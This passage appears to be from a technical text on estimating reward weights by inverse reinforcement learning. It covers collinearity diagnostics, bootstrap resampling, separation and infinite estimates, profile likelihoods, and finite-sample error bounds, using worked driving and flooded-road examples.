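An analyst can prevent wrong signs by constraining the estimates. *Statistical inference of travelers' route choice preferences with system-level data* (2022) estimates how travellers in Fresno, California, weigh travel time against attributes such as incidents, intersections and bus stops. It reports the correlations among these attributes, and during estimation it sets a coefficient to zero if it has an unexpected sign. In the acceleration and jerk example, this rule would set the jerk weight to zero in 24% of data sets, with an acceleration weight of about −1.5. A reader would conclude that the driver doesn't mind jerk, and would no longer see the wrong sign that might have raised suspicion.

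### Why pairwise correlations are not enough

The pairwise correlation is enough to detect near-redundancy between two features, but with three or more, one feature can be almost a combination of several others even when no pairwise correlation is high. Suppose an analyst records minutes standing still, minutes moving and, from a separate clock, total minutes. Standing and moving are uncorrelated and equally variable, and together they explain 99% of the variance of the total. The largest pairwise correlation is about 0.70, which between two features alone would only double the variance of the weights. Yet the variance inflation factor is 100 for the total and about 50 for each of the other two. Similarly, each of the three lane shares in the previous section is exactly determined by the other two, but if they vary equally, each pair has a correlation of just −0.5.

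*Visualizing Collinearity Diagnostics*, the documentation for the R package VisCollin, calls the common advice to inspect the correlation matrix "misguided" for this reason. Its example predicts fuel economy from six features of 406 car models. Engine size has correlations of 0.95 with the number of cylinders, 0.93 with weight and 0.90 with horsepower, so the four look like a single cluster. Fuller diagnostics show two separate near-dependencies, one between engine size and cylinders and the other between horsepower and weight.

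### Computing the diagnostics from H

In 1980, David Belsley, Edwin Kuh and Roy Welsch developed fuller diagnostics for regression. The same diagnostics apply to reward weights, with H in place of XᵀX.

To begin, divide each entry of H by the square roots of the two diagonal entries in its row and column. The result is a correlation matrix R, which does not depend on the units of the features. The variance inflation factor of weight j is the jth diagonal entry of R⁻¹, or equivalently

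VIFⱼ = Hⱼⱼ(H⁻¹)ⱼⱼ = 1/(1 − Rⱼ²),

where Rⱼ² is the share of feature j's variation that the other features explain together. It multiplies the variance of the weight, so its square root multiplies the standard error. For the lorry driver, the factors are 22 for speed, 5 for jerk and 27 for distance.

These factors show which weights suffer but not which features are involved with each other. For that one needs the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of R, from largest to smallest, and their eigenvectors. The condition index of the kth eigenvector is √(λ₁/λₖ). The square root is easy to forget when comparing it with the condition number used here, so a condition number of 199 corresponds to an index of 14. If Vⱼₖ is the jth entry of the kth eigenvector, then

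VIFⱼ = Σₖ Vⱼₖ²/λₖ,

and dividing each term by the total gives the variance-decomposition proportions, which attribute each weight's variance to the different eigenvectors. The lorry driver's are as follows.

| Condition index | Speed | Jerk | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| 4.4 | 7% | 88% | 2% |
| 11.4 | 92% | 10% | 97% |

In this example, faster manoeuvres leave less room, and speed and distance have a correlation of −0.98. The weakest combination accounts for nearly all the uncertainty in the weights on both features but little of the uncertainty in the jerk weight.

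SAS's *The REG Procedure*, the manual for a widely used regression program, gives the customary thresholds. Weak dependencies may begin to affect the estimates at a condition index of around 10. The component to look for has a high index and contributes more than about half the variance of two or more weights. The lorry driver's third row fits this description, as does the weak direction in the acceleration and jerk example, which has an index of 14 and contributes 99.5% of the variance of both weights. But the thresholds don't depend on the number of demonstrations or the size of the weights. An index of 14 that is ruinous with 100 demonstrations is tolerable with 50,000, so the standard errors are worth reporting as well.

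When transitions are random, the inflation factors from H no longer give the full loss of accuracy in feature matching. Any error in the weights used to evaluate H also affects these factors. When the dynamics are deterministic and the starting state is fixed, the analyst can check for this error by dividing the covariance matrix of the recorded feature returns by β, which estimates H without using fitted weights.

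### Resampling the demonstrations

The bootstrap is a check that needs fewer formulas. Each round draws n demonstrations at random with replacement from the n recorded ones, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The feature averages are then recomputed and the weights refitted, and the whole process is repeated perhaps a thousand times. The draws should be whole trajectories, because the steps within one depend on each other. The spread of the refitted weights estimates their sampling error even if no weights reproduce the expert exactly or the transitions are random, because the resampled averages vary with the same noise as the real ones.

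*Toward Optimal Statistical Inference in Noisy Linear Quadratic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two ways to turn the spread of bootstrap estimates into a confidence interval for an estimated control rule. One uses the quantiles of the estimates directly. The other uses their standard deviation and assumes a normal distribution. Either method can be applied to reward weights, but quantiles are more natural if the estimates are skewed.

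Each of the thousand refits normally requires solving for the softmax policy many times. Near the original estimate θ̂, a single step to θ̂ + H⁻¹(φ̂* − φ̂) is often enough, where φ̂* is the resampled average. This shortcut assumes constant curvature, so it is sensible to check it against a few complete refits.

A scatter plot of the refitted weights is more informative than separate intervals. In the acceleration and jerk example, the points would lie close to a line along which one weight rises as much as the other falls. Suppose the original sample happened to give poor estimates of −2 for acceleration and 0.5 for jerk. About 76% of the resamples would then also give a positive jerk weight, because the bootstrap centres on the estimate rather than on the true value of −0.5. The width of the 95% interval for the jerk weight would still show that its sign is uncertain. The interval runs from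 about −0.9 to 1.9, so it includes the true value along with many positive values.

Resampling cannot add behaviour that is missing from the recordings. If the lorry driver drops back in only one of 50 recordings, 36% of the resamples will omit that manoeuvre and have no finite best-fitting weights. An analyst who discards those failed fits will underestimate the uncertainty.

### Is it only a shortage of data?

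Some econometricians argue that collinearity is not a distinct problem. Econlib's *Multicollinearity and Micronumerosity* retells the argument of Arthur Goldberger, who coined "micronumerosity" as a grand name for having few observations. Correlated predictors produce large standard errors without biasing a regression, and these errors are correct because the data are uninformative about the separate effects. A small sample has the same effect, and econometricians do not think it needs a special theory.

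In a well-specified model, correlated features reduce the precision of the weight estimates as a smaller sample would. In the acceleration and jerk example, 100 demonstrations determine each weight about as accurately as two would if the features were uncorrelated. The large-sample estimates are centred on the true weights, and the standard error of 0.71 correctly reflects the uncertainty. Morrissey and Ruxton (2018) go further and argue that supposed cures for collinearity harm most biological analyses. The simplest cure, dropping a feature, does harm here too. Without jerk in the model, the estimated acceleration weight is about −1.5 with a standard error of 0.10, which looks precise but is five standard errors from the true value.

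The reply is much weaker if the model is slightly wrong, as reward models usually are. Winship and Western (2016) argue that near-collinearity also magnifies small specification errors, which a larger sample doesn't remove. Suppose our driver also dislikes being close to the car in front, but the analyst leaves this feature out. Its true weight is −1, its standard deviation is 1, and its correlations with acceleration and jerk are only 0.05 and 0.03. If acceleration and jerk were uncorrelated, the omission would shift their weights by about 0.05 and 0.03. At a correlation of 0.99, H⁻¹ turns these correlations into shifts of about −1 and +1. Even with unlimited data, the estimates approach −2.0 on acceleration and 0.5 on jerk.

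Extra demonstrations then make the driver's apparent liking for jerk look misleadingly certain. With 5,000 demonstrations, the standard errors are about 0.10, and the estimate is nearly five standard errors above zero. Standard errors allow only for sampling error. They do reflect the correlation between predictors, which is why the Econlib account holds that strong results from correlated predictors need no special caveat. However, *Multicollinearity* (Kalnins, 2018) found 64 articles in the *Strategic Management Journal* with pairs of large, opposite-signed coefficients on correlated variables and large t-statistics, and showed that such results may be false positives. Statistical Horizons, a statistics training company, similarly told a reader that collinearity is mainly a matter of statistical power when the model is correctly specified, but that it also makes estimates very sensitive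 to minor changes in the specification.

Even with a perfect model, more recordings of the same driver on the same roads will contain the same correlation between features. Liao (2012) contrasts designed experiments, where it may be possible to make the explanatory variables uncorrelated, with observational data, where it is not. It quotes Belsley's view that collinearity in observational data results from the process that generates the data. For reward weights, that process is the expert's behaviour in a particular environment, and an analyst can sometimes change the environment.

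Villin and colleagues measure the information in a set of demonstrations by adding up the curvature matrices of the environments they come from, so a drive in another environment helps most if its curvature is high in directions where the total is still low. In the acceleration and jerk example, 100 drives contribute 100 × 0.01 = 1 in the weak direction, the same as a single drive in an environment where the two features have the same standard deviations but are uncorrelated.

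## Features that hardly vary in the demonstrations

A variance inflation factor measures only how much correlation adds to the uncertainty of a weight. In a well-specified model with deterministic dynamics and a fixed starting state, the variance of the estimate of weight j is

βVIFⱼ/(nHⱼⱼ),

where Hⱼⱼ is feature j's diagonal entry in the curvature matrix. If the expert's choices hardly change the feature, Hⱼⱼ is close to zero. The weight is then hard to estimate even if the feature is uncorrelated with all the others and its inflation factor is 1.

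### Four reasons a feature may not vary

Suppose a yes/no feature equals 1 when a commuter drives through a flooded stretch of road, and it has the same value in every recording. The value could be constant for any of four reasons.

| Reason | Example | Weight | Do more demonstrations of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every available action gives the same value | All routes to work cross the same flooded bridge | Unidentifiable | No |
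| The environment never presents the feature | All the recordings come from a dry summer | Unidentifiable | No |
| The weight is large, so the expert avoids the feature | The commuter hates floods and takes the dry road | Weakly determined | Yes, but slowly |
| The temperature is low, so the expert is very consistent | The commuter mildly dislikes floods but almost never takes the worse road | Weakly determined | Yes, but slowly |

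The dry summer, the hatred of floods and the low temperature all produce a column of zeros. An analyst who stores only the roads driven cannot tell them apart, so it helps to record which other roads were open and whether they were flooded. The depth of the water on the bridge may vary from day to day, but on any given day it is the same for every route.

Villin and colleagues attribute unidentifiable directions to two kinds of reward change. The first changes the reward in states the expert cannot reach, such as flooded roads in a dry summer. The second adds bonuses that cancel out over a trajectory, like the earlier bonus for progress towards a fixed destination.

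The curvature at zero weights, where the modelled commuter chooses at random, helps to identify why the flood feature hardly varies. If the feature has no curvature even there, the cause is the available actions or the environment. If it has plenty of curvature at zero weights but very little at the fitted weights, the cause is the commuter's own consistency or dislike of floods.

Dislike and consistency are harder to separate from each other, since only the ratio θ/β affects behaviour. Having several features can help, because a low temperature reduces the variation in all of them, while a strong dislike of floods mainly affects one.

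### A hazard with a weight of −5

Suppose each demonstration contains one choice between two roads that are identical except that one is flooded. The weight on the flood is −5 and the temperature is 1. The commuter takes the flooded road with probability σ(−5) = 1/(1 + e⁵), which is about 0.0067, or about once in 150 choices.

Each demonstration contributes p(1 − p) to the curvature, where p is the probability that the commuter takes the flooded road. This is about 0.0066, compared with 0.25 at zero weights. After 100 demonstrations the total is 0.66, so the nominal standard error is 1/√0.66, or about 1.2, which is a quarter of the true weight. This figure is misleading because the estimate depends only on how many times the commuter took the flooded road, and that number is usually zero or one.

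| Floods accepted in 100 choices | Probability | Estimated weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | No finite estimate |
| 1 | 34% | −4.6 |
| 2 | 11% | −3.9 |
| 3 or more | 3% | −3.5 or closer to zero |

Every finite estimate is closer to zero than the true weight. If an analyst repeated the study many times and threw out the failed fits, the remaining estimates would average about −4.4.

If the commuter never accepts a flood, the recorded feature average is zero. The modelled average is positive for every finite weight, so no finite weight can match the recorded one. The likelihood of the 100 refusals is (1 + e^θ)⁻¹⁰⁰, which is 0.16 at a weight of −4, 0.51 at −5 and 0.97 at −8. The likelihood keeps rising towards 1 as the weight goes to minus infinity, so it never reaches a maximum.

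Software still reports a number, but that number depends on when the fitting stops. Gradient descent from zero with a step size of 1 reaches about −4.6 after 100 steps, −6.9 after 1,000 and −9.2 after 10,000. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume that the weights lie within a fixed distance of zero, so their estimator always has a finite answer, but in this case that answer is just the most negative weight the analyst allowed.

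### Separation

Statisticians call this problem separation. In 1984, Albert and Anderson showed that a logistic regression has at least one infinite estimate exactly when some weighted combination of the predictors divides the two outcomes perfectly, apart from possible ties. *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets* (2023) reports that infinite estimates can occur even in large samples, as in a probit regression, a closely related model, fitted to about 5.5 million observations with 37 predictors.

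Sablica, Hornik and Rusch (2026), in *The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, prove a corresponding result for a wide class of models that includes softmax choices among any number of options. For reward weights, separation means that some change v in the weights adds at least as much reward to the chosen option as to every rejected one in every recorded choice, and strictly more in at least one comparison. Moving the weights further along v then keeps raising the probability of the recorded choices. If no such v exists, the likelihood has a maximum at finite weights. A linear program can check whether such a v exists before any fitting.

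If the dynamics are deterministic, a whole demonstration is one softmax choice among trajectories. Separation then means that, under some reward function, every demonstration is exactly optimal and at least one available alternative is worse.

Separation can also affect the weights on features that vary a lot. This happens with the lorry driver of the earlier sections if none of the 50 recordings shows the driver dropping back. The combination speed + jerk + 4 × distance equals 12 for dropping back and 8 for the other three manoeuvres. Lowering the weights in the proportions 1, 1 and 4 therefore makes dropping back less likely without changing the odds among the other three. The estimates of all three weights go to minus infinity, even though speed and jerk vary widely in the recordings. The difference between the speed and jerk weights still has a finite estimate as long as the driver uses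 all three remaining manoeuvres.

Geyer (2009), in *Likelihood Inference in Exponential Families and Directions of Recession*, distinguishes directions along which the likelihood keeps rising from those along which it is constant. He considers the constant, unidentifiable directions harmless for inference because all the estimates along them describe the same behaviour. He also mentions that a nearly singular information matrix, the counterpart of H here, can indicate either an infinite estimate or near-collinear predictors. An analyst who finds a tiny eigenvalue at the fitted weights should therefore test for separation before attributing it to correlation.

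### Standard errors and profile likelihoods

Separation can make the most important feature look irrelevant. *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (Rusch, Sablica and Hornik, 2026) gives an example from a survey about visits to a Texas lake. Everyone who had paid the lake's annual user fee had also visited it, so the coefficient on the fee has no finite estimate. A standard program reported an estimate of 15.98 with a standard error of 603 and a p-value of 0.98, and gave no warning. Someone reading that output might well have dropped the fee from the model.

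The standard error is so large because the program computes it from the curvature of the likelihood at the point where the fitting stopped, and the likelihood is almost flat there. If a program stopped at −15 for the commuter who refused 100 floods, it would report a standard error of about 180. The usual test would then find no evidence that floods matter to the commuter, who never drives through them. The problem does not always produce large numbers. When Rusch and colleagues fitted a different type of model to the lake survey, the coefficient was 0.72 with a standard error of 0.08. Both values look ordinary, and only the warnings during fitting indicated a problem.

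A profile likelihood shows the uncertainty better. To compute it, one fixes the weight of interest at each of a range of values, refits all the other weights and records the highest likelihood reached. The usual 95% interval contains every value whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum.

| Floods accepted in 100 choices | Interval from the standard error | Interval from the profile likelihood |
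|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.6 to −2.6 | −7.5 to −3.1 |
| 0 | None that is meaningful | Everything below −3.9 |

If the recordings contain one accepted flood, the profile interval for the flood weight extends further towards strong dislike than towards indifference, because very negative weights are hard to rule out. If they contain none, the interval has no lower end, because the recordings rule out a mild dislike of floods but don't limit how strong the dislike might be.

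The cutoff of 1.92 comes from large-sample theory, and Rusch and colleagues note that this theory no longer applies under separation. Geyer proposes a one-sided interval that doesn't rely on it. The interval's bound is the weight at which the recorded result would have a probability of exactly 5%, which is −3.5 for 100 refusals. This bound is slightly weaker than −3.9, but it does have 95% confidence.

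The program can also compute the profile interval incorrectly. For the lake survey, it correctly gave the interval no upper limit but put the lower limit at −25.6, far on the wrong side of zero. Evaluating the profile curve on a grid of plausible weights is safer than letting the program search outwards from where the fit stopped.

### Very consistent experts

If the best action in some state is better than the alternative by Δ in total expected value, an expert with a low temperature β takes the worse action with probability of about exp(−Δ/β). That choice contributes about exp(−Δ/β)/β times the squared difference in the feature to the curvature. As β approaches zero, the exponential shrinks much faster than 1/β grows, so the curvature vanishes.

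The table below applies this to the flooded road. Lowering the commuter's temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes the ratio of weight to temperature from −5 to −10.

| Weight ÷ temperature | Chance of accepting a flood | Chance of no acceptance in 100 choices | Choices needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.7% | 0.8% | 62 |
| −5 | 0.67% | 51% | 450 |
| −7 | 0.09% | 91% | 3,300 |
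| −10 | 0.005% | 99.5% | 66,000 |

More demonstrations help in every row, but the number needed grows about twentyfold for each additional 3 units of dislike. At a ratio of −10, it is unrealistic to wait for the commuter to make a mistake.

A consistent expert can still be informative if some of the choices are close. Suppose the flooded road is sometimes faster, and the commuter values each minute saved at 1. A saving of five minutes then offsets the flood. If the weight on minutes is known, one choice with a five-minute saving at a temperature of 1 contributes 0.25 to the curvature for the flood weight, as much as 38 choices without a time saving. At a very low temperature, the commuter would refuse almost every flood that saves less than five minutes and accept almost every one that saves more. The time saving at which the choices switch gives the ratio of the two weights.

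Even so, their scale may have no finite estimate, because choices that switch cleanly are also separated. *Computationally efficient likelihood inference in exponential families* (2018) analyses such a case, in which one predictor takes eight values from 10 to 90 and the outcome changes from 0 to 1 between 40 and 60. Its one-sided intervals, based on Geyer's method, show that the probability almost certainly rises from near zero at 10 to near one at 90. But they are too wide to show where the rise happens, since a less consistent person could have produced the same eight outcomes by luck.

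### Standardizing does not help

Dividing the feature by its standard deviation reduces the standard error, but it shrinks the true weight by the same factor. In the flood example, the standard deviation under the commuter's true policy is 0.082, so a flood counts as 12.3 instead of 1, and the true weight changes from −5 to −0.41. The curvature per demonstration rises from 0.0066 to 1, and the standard error after 100 demonstrations falls from 1.2 to 0.10, which is still about 24% of the true weight's magnitude.

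Like any change of units, standardizing leaves the standard error at the same fraction of the weight. There is still a 51% chance that the recordings contain no accepted flood, in which case the recorded standard deviation is zero and the feature can't be divided by it. Standardizing can make the numerical fitting more stable and changes how penalties affect the weights, but it adds no information about the commuter.

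### What absence may be taken to mean

If the expert could have chosen a feature but never did, its absence is evidence about its weight. Someone indifferent to floods would refuse five in a row with probability 1/32, so five refusals are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the weight is negative. After 100 refusals, one can conclude with the same confidence that the weight is below −3.5, which is a lower bound on the strength of the dislike.

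The bounds depend on how many chances the commuter had to take a flooded road. If floods occur on one day in 50, 100 demonstrations include only about two floods. After two refusals, the 95% upper bound on the weight is +1.2, so the commuter may even like floods. These bounds also assume that the roads are otherwise identical. If the flooded road was also always the slower one, a dislike of delay could explain all the refusals.

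If there were no opportunities, the likelihood is the same for every flood weight, so the recordings provide no evidence about that weight. This is easy to overlook in a table of results, because a fit that starts from zero will report a weight of exactly zero, which looks like indifference to flooding. The modelled and recorded averages are both zero whatever the weight is, so the gradient never moves the weight from its starting value.

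Such a misreading can be dangerous when a robot uses the weights in a new environment. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who writes a reward function for a robot that must reach a target and prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer tests it on maps without lava and doesn't think to penalize lava. If the robot optimizes the reward as written on a map with lava, it may drive through the lava to reach its target.

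*Inverse Reward Design* treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, but only on the training maps. One of the paper's approximations generates the demonstrations that this reward would produce on those maps, then applies inverse reinforcement learning to them. The training maps contain no lava, so every lava weight leads to the same behaviour and the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start. The robot then samples many weight vectors that fit the evidence and plans for the worst of them. In simulations on test maps with 5% lava, robots that planned this way entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward.

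The robot avoids lava in this experiment because of its planning rule, since the evidence is just as compatible with lava being highly rewarding. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, and they suggest asking the designer follow-up questions. Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because the zero point of the features is usually arbitrary but affects the robot's choices. If one of two actions has all its features set to zero, the robot chooses it unless the other action is better under every sampled weight vector. The average feature values from the training map worked best as the reference point in their comparison.

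### Shared features and one feature per state

How often a feature varies also depends on how the analyst defines it. A single flood feature pools the evidence from every flooded road. If the commuter refuses each of 100 flooded roads once, the 95% upper bound on the shared feature's weight is −3.5. With a separate flood feature for each road, the upper bound on each weight rises to +2.9. But pooling assumes that the commuter dislikes all floods equally.

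Sanghvi and colleagues tested reward estimation in a grid world with obstacles, using three shared features for paths, obstacles and the goal. They compared maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which matches feature averages, with two faster methods from economics that start from an estimate of the expert's policy in each state. Feature matching performed well with only a few demonstrations, while the other two methods needed more to perform as well. In a further test, they withheld the expert's policy estimates for every state below a diagonal corridor. Feature matching still performed well, but the economics method they tested could not recover the reward.

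They then used MountainCar, a standard problem in which a weak car has to build up momentum to climb out of a valley. They divided its positions and velocities into 10,000 states and gave each state its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. All three methods performed poorly with little data and reached similarly good results at around 400 demonstrations.

The contrast is consistent with the idea that rarely visited states provide little information about their own features, but the experiments do not isolate that cause. The two environments differ in size and difficulty, and the researchers also had to estimate MountainCar's transition probabilities from expert trajectories, so part of the improvement may have come from better estimates of those probabilities. They measured success by the likelihood of the expert's behaviour, the value lost by acting on the estimated reward,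 and an overall distance between reward functions. An estimated reward can score well on all three measures even if the weight of a rarely visited state is badly wrong, so 400 demonstrations may be far too few to estimate all 10,000 weights individually.

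## How many demonstrations accurate weights need

The formula βH⁻¹/n describes the errors in the weights when n is large, but it doesn't show when n is too small. It fails completely for the commuter who refuses 100 floods. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove an error bound that holds once n reaches a specific finite value, and a limit on how much any other method could improve on it. However, their measure counts errors in weak directions less, so an estimate can have a small error by that measure and still have badly wrong weights.

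### The upper bound

The theorem assumes a reward that is linear in d features and n independent demonstrations from one expert. It also assumes that the analyst knows the temperature and the transition rule, and that the weights lie within a fixed distance of zero. The feature return of a trajectory, or of any final part of one, must have length at most F, and the summed feature advantages Z(τ) must have length at most B. With deterministic transitions and a fixed start, B = 2F is always enough. H must also have a positive smallest eigenvalue λ_min at θ*, the weights that unlimited data would give. If some directions are unidentifiable, the analyst can project them out, and λ_min is then the smallest positive eigenvalue.

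The curvature-weighted error of an estimate θ̂ is

‖θ̂ − θ*‖²_H = (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀH(θ̂ − θ*),

with H evaluated at θ*. It multiplies the squared error along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's curvature. Once n is large enough, the theorem guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that

‖θ̂ − θ*‖²_H ≤ C [d* log(1/δ)/n + F² log²(1/δ)/(λ_min n²)],

where C is a numerical constant that does not depend on the problem. The second term shrinks much faster than the first, so for large n the first one matters.

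The effective dimension is d* = tr(GH⁻¹), where G is again the covariance of the expert's feature return and the trace tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Each eigenvector of H contributes the variance of the feature return in its direction, divided by the curvature in that direction. In a well-specified model with deterministic dynamics and a fixed start, G = βH, so every direction contributes β and d* = βd.

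Weak and strong directions therefore contribute equally. With 100 demonstrations in the acceleration and jerk example, the variance of the estimate is 0.005 along the strong direction and 1 along the weak one. Multiplying each variance by its curvature (1.99 and 0.01, respectively) gives 0.01 in both cases. The total is 0.02, the same as for two uncorrelated features.

The factor β in βd is an effect of scale and does not mean that a cooler expert is easier to learn from. Doubling the weights and the temperature together doubles the curvature-weighted error without changing behaviour. Dividing the error by β removes this effect.

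### From feature errors to weight errors

The proof adapts a method that Ostrovskii and Bach (2018), in *Finite-sample Analysis of M-estimators using Self-concordance*, developed for estimates that minimize an average loss. It starts from the fact that the demonstrations enter the loss only through φ̂. If e = φ̂ − φ_E is the error in the recorded feature averages, the loss on the sample is

L̂(θ) = L(θ) − θ·e,

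where L is the loss with unlimited data. The sampling error tilts the loss like a bowl on an uneven table, and leaves its curvature alone. Ostrovskii and Bach have a harder problem, because in the regressions they study the sample distorts the curvature too.

The estimate θ̂ lies where the slope of the true loss equals e. If the curvature were constant, θ̂ − θ* would be exactly H⁻¹e. By the limit given earlier, the curvature changes by a factor of at most exp(Bℓ/β) when the weights move a distance ℓ, a property statisticians call pseudo-self-concordance.

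To see why, take a direction v. The curvature along v is the average of (v·Z)²/β. Moving the weights in a unit direction u changes the curvature at the rate E[(v·Z)²(u·Z)]/β². Since u·Z is at most B, this rate is at most B/β times the curvature. For the flooded road, where the commuter accepts with probability p and β = 1, the curvature is p(1 − p) and its rate of change is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is never larger than the curvature.

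Consider the ellipsoid of weights whose distance from θ*, measured as ‖θ − θ*‖_H, is at most r = β√λ_min/B. Inside it, the curvature stays within a factor of e (2.718) of its value at θ*. Between θ* and any point of the ellipsoid, the slope of the true loss then rises at least 1 − 1/2.718, or 0.63, times as much as constant curvature would make it rise. It follows that

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_H ≤ 1.58 ‖e‖_{H⁻¹}

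whenever θ̂ lies in the ellipsoid. The norm on the right uses H⁻¹, so it magnifies feature errors in weak directions. The average of its square is exactly d*/n, and a standard concentration inequality, Bernstein's, shows that it rarely exceeds this average by much. The same inequality produces the 1/n² term, which allows for occasional trajectories with extreme features.

We still need to show that θ̂ lies in the ellipsoid. It does if ‖e‖_{H⁻¹} is below 0.63r, because the true loss then rises too steeply towards the boundary for the tilt to move the minimum outside. With a larger tilt, the tilted loss may have no minimum, as with the 100 refused floods.

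### A limit on every other method

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, in the well-specified deterministic case, a better estimator could improve only the constants and logarithms. For any neighbourhood of any weight vector, once n is large enough, every estimator has some true weight vector in that neighbourhood for which the curvature-weighted error is at least cβd/n with probability at least one half.

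The proof uses Fano's method, which reduces estimation to guessing from a finite set. An adversary chooses at least 8^d candidate weight vectors, picks one at random and generates n demonstrations from it. A sufficiently accurate estimator would reveal which candidate the adversary picked. Identifying one of 8^d candidates takes 3d bits of information, but the adversary places the candidates so close together that n demonstrations carry at most d/4 bits about the choice. Fano's inequality converts this shortfall into a lower bound on the probability of guessing wrong. With two weights, there are at least 64 candidates, the demonstrations carry at most half a bit of the six required, and any guessing method is wrong at least 75% of the time.

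The upper and lower bounds scale the same way with n, d and β, but their constants are very different. The constant in the lower bound is about 0.00015, while the leading constant in the upper bound is about 37 at 95% confidence. The large-sample formula gives an average error of βd/n, with a constant of 1, so neither bound is a good estimate of the actual error.

### Where ill-conditioning comes back

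People who interpret weights usually care about the ordinary squared error, which counts every direction equally. It can be as large as the curvature-weighted error divided by λ_min. For large n in the well-specified deterministic case, its average is

(β/n)(1/λ₁ + 1/λ₂ + … + 1/λ_d),

and a single small eigenvalue can dominate this sum.

The next table compares two uncorrelated features (λ_min = 1) with the pair correlated at 0.99 (λ_min = 0.01). The first four rows use the large-sample formulas. The last row uses the explicit constants in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's proof at 95% confidence and assumes F = 3 and B = 6.

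| | λ_min = 1 | λ_min = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature-weighted squared error, n = 100 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Ordinary squared error, n = 100 | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| Upper limit on the ordinary error from dividing by λ_min | 0.02 | 2.0 |
| Demonstrations for an ordinary squared error of 0.02 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Demonstrations before the theorem applies | 2,100 | 210,000 |

Dividing the curvature-weighted error by λ_min overstates the ordinary error by a factor of two here, because the division is exact only for error along the weak direction, and half of the weighted error lies along the strong one.

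The factor 1/λ_min also limits other estimators. If the adversary in the guessing game places the candidates along the weak direction, the same argument shows that no method can keep the ordinary squared error below a constant times β/(nλ_min) throughout a neighbourhood. For large n, an analyst who wants smaller errors needs more demonstrations, demonstrations with more curvature, or outside information about the weights.

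### Similar behaviour from different weights

The curvature-weighted error measures how much the behaviour at θ̂ differs from the behaviour at θ*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from one distribution over trajectories to another is the average drop in a trajectory's log-probability when the second distribution replaces the one that generated it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, inside the ellipsoid, the divergence between the behaviour at θ* and at θ̂ lies between 0.37 and 0.72 times ‖θ̂ − θ*‖²_H/β. This factor approaches one half for small errors, so the average divergence in the well-specified deterministic case is about d/(2n).

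With 100 demonstrations and two features, the divergence is 0.01, whether or not the features are correlated. The probability of any event, such as braking hard at least once, can then differ between the two models by at most about 7 percentage points. Someone with both models would need around 300 more drives before the evidence favoured the true one by 20 to 1.

The driver's true weights are −1 on acceleration and −0.5 on jerk. Suppose one analyst estimates them as −0.95 and −0.45, which is nearly right, and another estimates −0.29 and −1.21, which reverses their ranking. But both errors have a curvature-weighted size of 0.01, so the two sets of weights predict this driver's behaviour about equally well.

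A further result in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows even more clearly that predictions can be accurate when the weights are not. It applies to maximum likelihood, which gives the same estimate as feature matching when the dynamics are deterministic and the start is fixed. The result bounds the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between two distributions, which ranges from 0 to 2. The bound is of order d/n up to a logarithm, holds for every n, and does not depend on λ_min. In the acceleration and jerk example, if the weights have length at most 2, the proof's constants give a bound of about 0.1 after 1,000 demonstrations. The bound is the same for a correlation of 0.99 or 0.9999, although at 0.9999 each weight would still have a standard error of more than 2.

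### How many demonstrations before the bound applies

The number of demonstrations the theorem requires is of order

(B/(βλ_min)) log(1/δ) max(Bd*/β, F).

Reducing λ_min from 1 to 0.01 multiplies this number by 100, which gives the 210,000 in the table. That is about 40 times the 5,000 demonstrations that the large-sample formula requires to estimate each weight to within a standard error of 0.10.

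Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a version that needs no minimum n, but its bound is larger by a factor that grows with B and with the permitted range of weights. If the weights have length at most 2, this version limits the curvature-weighted error after 100 demonstrations to about 23,000. The permitted range already limits the error to 32, so the bound does not narrow the possible error in the example as it stands.

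The 210,000-demonstration requirement is partly an artefact of how the features are represented in the proof. As long as the limits on the weights do not bind, replacing acceleration and jerk with their sum and difference, each divided by its standard deviation, makes the curvature matrix the identity without changing the fitted behaviour. If the new feature returns also satisfy F = 3 and B = 6, the theorem applies from 2,100 demonstrations, as it does for uncorrelated features. But the change of features does not make the estimated weights on the original features more precise. After 2,100 demonstrations, their standard errors are still about 0.15, compared with 0.02 without the correlation.

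The new units also help to judge the standard errors for n = 100 in the earlier sections. An error of length 1 along the weak direction could change the curvature by a factor of e⁶, about 400. But if B = 6 holds in the new units, the weak combination of the original features stays within 0.6 of its average, and the factor is at most e^0.6, or 1.8. Those standard errors are therefore rough but of the right order of magnitude.

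Changing units in this way does not lower the minimum for the flooded road. Standardizing its feature raises the smallest eigenvalue to 1 but also raises B, so the minimum stays at about 8,300 choices. This is still cautious, since 450 choices give a 95% chance of at least one accepted flood. But some minimum of order 1/λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue before standardizing, is unavoidable here, because the estimate is infinite until the commuter accepts a flood, which happens about once in every 1/λ_min choices.

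Ostrovskii and Bach's analysis separates the two cases more clearly. For logistic regression, which covers independent choices between two options, their minimum sample size depends on ρ, the smallest number for which ρ times the curvature is at least the average squared feature difference in every direction. Near-collinear features reduce both quantities together and leave ρ unchanged, whereas a very consistent expert reduces only the curvature, which raises ρ. For a commuter indifferent to floods, ρ is 4, and for one who gives them a weight of −5, it is about 150. If the feature differences follow a normal distribution, Ostrovskii and Bach show that ρ grows no faster than the cube of the typical difference in reward between the two options, but for an unfavorable distribution it can be enormous.

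### Imperfect models and unvisited states

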